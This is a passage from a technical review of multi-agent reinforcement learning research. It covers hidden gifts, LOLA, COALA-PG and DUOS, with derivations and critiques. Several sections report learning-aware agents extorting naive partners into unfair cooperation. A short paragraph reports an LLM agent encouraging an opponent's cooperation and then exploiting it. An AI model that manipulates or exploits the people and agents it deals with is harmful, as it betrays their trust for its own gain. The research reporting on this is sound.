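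## Hidden gifts and the effects of an act on what others learn

A missing input can also stop agents from learning to help in settings without reputations. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study agents that benefit from each other's acts without seeing them. They call these acts hidden gifts. For example, a neighbour leaves the parking space in front of your house free while you are out, and you benefit when you come home, though you never saw the neighbour decide.

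### One key for two doors

The task puts two agents, two locked doors and one key at random places on a four-by-four grid. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. It can move, turn, pick up the key, drop it, or use it to open its own door, which earns a reward of 0.5. The episode ends after 150 steps, or earlier if both doors are open, in which case each agent gets a further reward of 1. To get this further reward, the first agent to open its door has to drop the key where the other can find it.

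An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent has already used it. Unlike a donor in the donation game, an agent that drops the key after opening its door gives up nothing, because it no longer needs the key. As long as the other agent sometimes opens its door, dropping the key raises the expected reward of both, so never dropping it can't be the best policy.

Malenfant and Richards compared nine algorithms, with 10 runs of each. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN learn a value for the whole team and divide it among the agents. MAPPO and COMA use a central critic, and SAF lets the agents exchange information through a learned channel. IPPO and a plain actor-critic policy gradient train the agents separately. All nine reached the collective reward less often than agents acting at random, which did so in only a few percent of episodes.

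| Algorithm | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN | Hold the key or avoid it, and never drop it |
| MAPPO, SAF | Open their own doors, then almost never drop the key |
| IPPO | One agent drops the key more often while the other drops it less, then the reverse |
| COMA | Drop the key occasionally, without collective success |
| Plain policy gradient | Drop the key occasionally, with some collective success |

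The order in which the agents learn may explain why they did worse than chance, though this is an inference, not the paper's account. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door usually gets less reward. If keeping the key gives it a 60% chance of opening the door, dropping it early lowers its expected reward by roughly 0.3. Dropping the key after opening the door helps only if the other agent then finishes the task, which is very unlikely at first. A new policy hardly distinguishes the two situations, so it learns to drop the key less often in both. By the time the other agent could make good use of the key, drops are too rare to provide many useful samples. The single output in the worked example similarly moved towards refusing everyone, although helping good recipients was beneficial.

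### The input that made a difference

Malenfant and Richards first gave the agents two more inputs, showing whether their own door was open and whether they held the key. Collective success stayed below the random level. When they also added each agent's own last action, the plain policy-gradient agents did much better than random, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed.

Their explanation is that the agents had not been able to see themselves drop the key. An agent that received its last action as an input, and had a recurrent network to remember it, could connect the collective reward to its earlier drop. Providing one past action worked about as well as providing eight or sixteen, and shuffling the order of eight past actions reduced success to almost zero.

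The explanation is incomplete, because a score-function update credits the drop with the return that followed, whether or not the agent remembers the drop. Seeing its last action might instead help the agent choose its next one. After a drop the key is nearby, and an agent that has learned to pick up keys will tend to pick it up again. If the agent can tell that it has just dropped the key, it can learn to walk away. But the input showing that its own door was open should also have let it learn this, yet adding that input didn't help.

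Either way, the useful information was about the agent's own act rather than the other agent's. The recipient can use the key without knowing it is a gift. Hiding the gift prevents the recipient from returning the favour to the agent that dropped the key, but it may not be what made this task hard. Testing a version in which agents can see each other drop the key would settle the question.

The failures of the multi-agent methods probably have several causes. Malenfant and Richards suspect that when agents share value updates, the agent that got no reward drowns out the signal from the one that did. They don't settle why the PPO methods failed, but suggest that PPO's limit on the size of each update may be the cause. In a simpler test with one agent, one key and one door, PPO and the plain policy gradient learned the task, but Q-learning never got above 50%, even after an extensive search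 for better settings. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN build on Q-learning, so part of their failure may be unrelated to gifts.

Delayed reward also explains only part of the difficulty. In one variant, the policy-gradient agents received an immediate reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening their door. They learned faster but still struggled. Changing which agent moved first from episode to episode also reduced success, and choosing the first mover at random nearly eliminated it, which suggests that the successful pairs relied on a fixed order. These pairs may also have been less independent than "decentralised" implies, because the paper's list of settings describes their policy network as joint and only their critics as separate.

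### A correction for the shared reward

To make learning steadier, Malenfant and Richards add a term to the policy gradient. They first split an agent's expected return into an individual and a collective part:

$$J = J_d + J_c, \qquad J_c = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T r^c\big],$$

where $r^c$ is the collective reward and $T$ the step at which it arrives. The standard derivation of the policy gradient looks one step ahead, to the next reward and the value of the next state, and treats the derivative of the reward itself as zero. Malenfant and Richards argue that this is wrong for $r^c$, because it depends on the other agent's policy, which changes during training.

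They estimate the missing derivative by weighting $r^c$ by the log-probability of the final action, assuming that the two factors are independent, and dividing the weight out again. Repeating the substitution for every later step gives

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i\,Q^i + \Psi\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\nabla_{\theta^j}J_c\big], \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_c]}.$$

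Here $i$ is the learner, $j$ the other agent, and $\pi_c$ the policy at the final step. A simpler version, called self-correction, replaces the second derivative with the learner's own gradient, $\Psi\,\nabla_{\theta^i}J_c$, so it needs no access to the other agent.

The derivation is flawed. The collective reward is always 1, so a learner's parameters change only how often it arrives, which the score function already accounts for. The ordinary gradient omits the learner's effect on what the other agent learns, but the new term doesn't calculate that effect. The derivation also adds a matrix of second derivatives to a vector.

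Self-correction avoids the matrix problem. It gives the gradient of the collective reward extra weight, which grows as the agent becomes more certain of its final action. If all six actions are equally likely, the size of $\Psi$ is $1/\ln 6 \approx 0.56$. If one action has a probability of 0.95 and the others share the rest equally, its size is about 3.6. As printed, $\Psi$ is negative and would push against the collective reward. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign, because agents trained with the term reversed competed for the key.

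Malenfant and Richards trained policy-gradient agents for 26,000 episodes, giving them the last action as an input. All versions reached fairly high success rates, plotted on a scale that runs to about 60%. Without a correction, the success rate varied widely and had steep spikes. An entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its choices, affected this variance only in the early episodes. The full correction lowered the variance a little. Self-correction lowered it most and made success more reliable.

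These figures describe the success rate, not the gradient estimate, so they don't show that the correction makes the gradient less noisy. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.996 between the size of the self-correction term and collective success. This is expected because the program computes the term from collective rewards. Multiplying the collective reward by two or three would be a useful comparison, because it might work just as well.

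### When a partner learns from an act

The correction is inspired by LOLA, a method that includes the effect missing from the hidden-gift derivation. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that an agent's partner learns partly from the agent's behaviour. An ordinary policy gradient leaves this out because it treats the partner's policy as fixed.

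A small version of the donation game shows what difference it makes. (The calculation is original.) Two agents play many rounds with $b = 5$ and $c = 1$. Agent 1 helps with probability $u$ if agent 2 has just helped, and with probability $v$ if it has just refused. Agent 2 helps with probability $q$, whatever agent 1 does. Their average payoffs per round are

$$V^1 = bq - c\,[qu + (1-q)v], \qquad V^2 = b\,[qu + (1-q)v] - cq.$$

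With $q$ fixed, agent 1 only loses by helping. The slopes of its payoff are $-cq$ in $u$ and $-c(1-q)$ in $v$, so it learns to refuse always. Against a partner that never changes, that is the correct answer. But suppose agent 2 is learning too. The slope of its own payoff is

$$\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial q} = b\,(u-v) - c,$$

so it will help more often if agent 1's response to help exceeds its response to refusal by more than 0.2.

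LOLA lets an agent see one step ahead. Instead of $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, agent 1 maximises its payoff after agent 2 has taken one ordinary learning step, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, where $\eta$ is agent 2's learning rate. The gradient then becomes

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The second derivative measures how agent 1's parameters change the direction in which agent 2 learns. The factor in front of it measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 moves in that direction.

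If $u$, $v$ and $q$ all start at one half, the slopes in the example are now $-0.5 + 25\eta$ for $u$ and $-0.5 - 25\eta$ for $v$. When $\eta$ exceeds 0.02, agent 1 learns tit-for-tat, helping after help and refusing after refusal. The term for the partner's learning has turned a constant policy into a conditional one, although agent 2 never responds to anything within the game.

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. With exact gradients, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06. With gradients estimated from samples, they played it 66% of the time and averaged −1.17. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 in both cases.

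To do this, a LOLA learner needs its partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and it must compute or estimate second derivatives. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that instead fits a model to the partner's observed actions. In the coin game, agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for agents with fitted models. Ordinary learners collected coins indiscriminately, so using fitted models removed most of the improvement.

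LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the result arrogance, because each agent expects to steer the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same tendency to press ahead, expecting the opponent to comply.

### Putting the partner's learning inside the episode

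*Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2025) removes the need for second derivatives by redefining an episode. In its method, COALA-PG, a long episode contains $M$ ordinary episodes of $T$ steps each. The partner is a naive learner, which updates its policy as if everyone else were fixed. The partner plays $B$ copies of each ordinary episode in parallel, updates its policy from that batch, and starts the next episode. The learning-aware agent keeps its parameters fixed throughout the long episode, and a recurrent network lets it use everything it has observed since the long episode began.

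The partner's parameters are now part of the environment's hidden state, and the partner's learning rule is part of how that state changes. A policy gradient for the long episode therefore has to include the effect of the agent's actions on the partner's learning, as it includes any other delayed effect.

Let $b$ number the parallel copies and $l$ the steps of the long episode. The agent maximises

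$$\bar J(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l} r_l^b\right].$$

The probability of a long episode is a product of many factors. Some are the agent's own action probabilities, $\pi_\varphi(a_l^b\mid h_l^b)$, where $h_l^b$ is the history so far. The others describe chance events, the partner's actions and the partner's updates. Given what has already happened, none of these depends on $\varphi$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating leaves only the agent's own terms:

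$$\nabla\bar J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_b\sum_l \nabla\log\pi_\varphi(a_l^b\mid h_l^b)\;\frac1B\sum_{b'}\sum_{l'\ge l} r_{l'}^{b'}\right].$$

An action in one copy can affect the other copies only after the partner's next update. Until then, their rewards are unrelated noise, and the program can leave them out without introducing bias. If the current ordinary episode ends at step $e$, the weight on the action becomes

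$$\frac1B\sum_{l'=l}^{e} r_{l'}^{b} \;+\; \frac1B\sum_{b'}\sum_{l'>e} r_{l'}^{b'}.$$

This is the score-function estimator with a longer horizon. It doesn't need the derivative of the partner's update because the sampled rewards already reflect the update's consequences, just as REINFORCE doesn't need a model of other agents. It is unbiased because the sampled updates come from the partner's actual learning process, including its randomness. LOLA instead differentiates through a model of that process, so the two methods differ in much the same way as REINFORCE and the analytic gradient do in the reputation game.

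The first sum needs the factor $1/B$ because the partner averages its update over the whole batch, so a single action changes that update by only about one part in $B$. Suppose cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1, and cooperating in every copy would raise its later return by $x$. One act of cooperation then changes $\bar J$ by $(-1+x)/B$, which is positive if $x > 1$. M-FOS, an earlier method that Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from its published code, omits the factor from the current reward, so its update uses $-1 + x/B$ instead. At $B = 16$, $x$ would have to exceed 16 before the agent learned to cooperate. This estimation error favours defection, and more data does not remove it.

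COALA-PG works without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule, but it requires many partners. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments with mixed opponents, training took 3,000 iterations with 128 opponents each, three quarters of them naive. Each agent therefore trained against about 288,000 naive learners, each learning from its starting policy. That is feasible in a simulation but not with human partners, who can't start over.

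### Extortion first, then cooperation

An agent that can influence its partner's learning has no reason to be fair. In the donation example, agent 2 learns to help whenever $u - v$ exceeds 0.2, so agent 1 can set $v = 0$ and $u = 0.25$. Agent 2 then learns to always help and gets 0.25 per round, while agent 1 gets 4.75. Each would get 4 if both always helped.

Meulemans and colleagues found this kind of extortion in their prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each agent 1 and mutual defection pays 0. They used exact gradients to train learning-aware agents against naive ones. The learning-aware agents learned to make their partners cooperate on unfair terms, even if they had started by always defecting. Rewarding a partner that happened to cooperate made it cooperate more, so the gradient led away from constant defection.

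When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative, since each one's policy made cooperation the better choice for the other. Agents also learned to cooperate if they trained from the start in a group that included naive learners. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. None of them changed its policy during a long episode, so no agent could observe its actions affecting what another learned.

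The sampled version gave the same results. Long episodes contained 20 games of 10 rounds, and the agents weren't told what kind of partner they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another. Agents trained with M-FOS, or with a policy gradient that ignored the parallel copies, ended up defecting. A COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent learned to cooperate with each other, averaging about 0.85 each, so M-FOS could learn to cooperate with a partner that made cooperation worthwhile.

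The analysis also explains why LOLA cooperates at all. LOLA models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, that learner still behaves much like the partner, so the agent trains against a mixture of a naive learner and a learner like itself. With 20 simulated updates, the resemblance fades. Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents using 20 updates earned little because each tried to extort the other.

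The larger test of COALA-PG is a game in which two agents collect apples from an orchard beside a river. Dirt accumulates in the river, and apples stop growing once there are three patches of it. Either agent can clean the river, but the other benefits just as much and can stay in the orchard. An agent can also zap the other, freezing it for five steps. In long episodes of 6,400 steps against naive learners, COALA-PG agents got the learners to do more of the cleaning and less zapping, and earned more than agents trained with the other sampled methods. The naive learners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with the others. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained with the other methods did.

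All these results come from two-player games, and the results for the sampled methods come from only five runs each. In a larger population, an agent's behavior would be a smaller part of what each partner learns from, and its influence would be harder to detect.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Members of the same team have since argued that the special gradient is unnecessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with A2C, an ordinary actor-critic method, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The partner was another learner in half of the episodes and a randomly drawn fixed strategy in the rest. To do well against the fixed strategies, an agent had to work out during the episode whom it was playing and adapt. Adapting in this way made it vulnerable to extortion by the other learners, and the agents ended up cooperating.

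Here the relevant adaptation happens within one episode, through the network's memory, so an ordinary policy gradient can capture an agent's influence on it. Weis and colleagues tested this and found that agents defected if they trained only against other learners. Agents also defected if they were told their partner's identity at the start of each episode, because they no longer had to infer anything from the partner's conduct. More information led to a worse outcome, the opposite of what happened with the shared key. Baker's agents also failed to develop reciprocity when they knew who their teammates were.

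Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, train the learning rule itself. After each match, their method, DUOS, uses an agent's recent experience to update its policy. By the end of a series of matches, a naive learner playing against DUOS cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS using its final policy throughout, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS changed over time, an effect that an analysis of fixed policies would miss.

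DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, but in the coin game its rule reduced to plain REINFORCE. COALA-PG came last in the prisoner's dilemma, but the version tested was a reconstruction trained to influence naive learners, without the mixed group that Meulemans and colleagues had found essential to cooperation.

| Method | What it needs to know about its partners | What training requires |
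|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters or a fitted model, payoffs, learning rule | Second derivatives |
| COALA-PG | Their observed actions | Many partners that learn during the episode |
| A2C with mixed partners | Their observed actions | Other learners and varied fixed strategies |
| DUOS | Their observed actions | Many series of matches, with exact payoffs |

Advantage Alignment is a further alternative that avoids second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which changes only the advantage, meaning how much better an act turned out than expected:

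$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t.$$

The sum in brackets is positive if things have recently gone well for agent $i$, and the formula then reinforces acts that benefit agent $j$. If things have gone badly, it reinforces acts that harm $j$. The learning rule thus builds in a form of reciprocity, and it requires an estimate of the other agents' advantages. Lee and colleagues left this method out of their tournament because their copy of it failed the reproduction checks.

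Researchers have also begun to test such influence on language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that in the prisoner's dilemma, the influencing agent reduced its own cooperation sooner when its opponent started out more cooperative. When the opponent began by defecting, the agent had to spend longer encouraging it before exploiting it.

### How these effects differ from reputation

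In a reputation game, a partner can respond to an act without learning anything, because the act changes the record that its policy depends on. Lin and colleagues assume fixed partners, so the reciprocity gradient includes only this kind of response. In the donation example with $u$, $v$ and $q$ at one half, this gradient would give slopes of −0.5 for both $u$ and $v$, and the learner would always refuse. The 25$\eta$ that LOLA adds comes entirely from the change in agent 2's policy.

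The shared key bypasses reputation in another way. Nobody sees the drop, so nobody can judge it, and a gradient that passed only through judgements would be zero. The drop affects the other agent through the key's position. If that agent had a fixed policy and the learner could see the whole grid, dropping the key would be an ordinary single-agent action with a delayed reward.

Learning and reputation are harder to separate when partners form private opinions, because a belief that a partner revises after every act works like a reputation that only that partner can read. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) differentiates through agents' beliefs about each other instead of through their policy parameters. The method improved behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games, but in hidden-role games it was sensitive to critic quality and gradient scale.

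Partners outside a simulation will often read reputations and also keep learning. For one such partner with parameters $\theta^2$, the learner's full gradient would be

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta^1} = \left.\frac{dJ}{d\theta^1}\right|_{\theta^2\ \text{fixed}} + \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{d\theta^2}{d\theta^1}.$$

The reciprocity gradient calculates the first term, including all the paths through reputation. The second term can matter even when the first gives no incentive to help. For instance, if the partner currently ignores reputation, a learner that consistently rewards a good record may teach the partner to protect its own.
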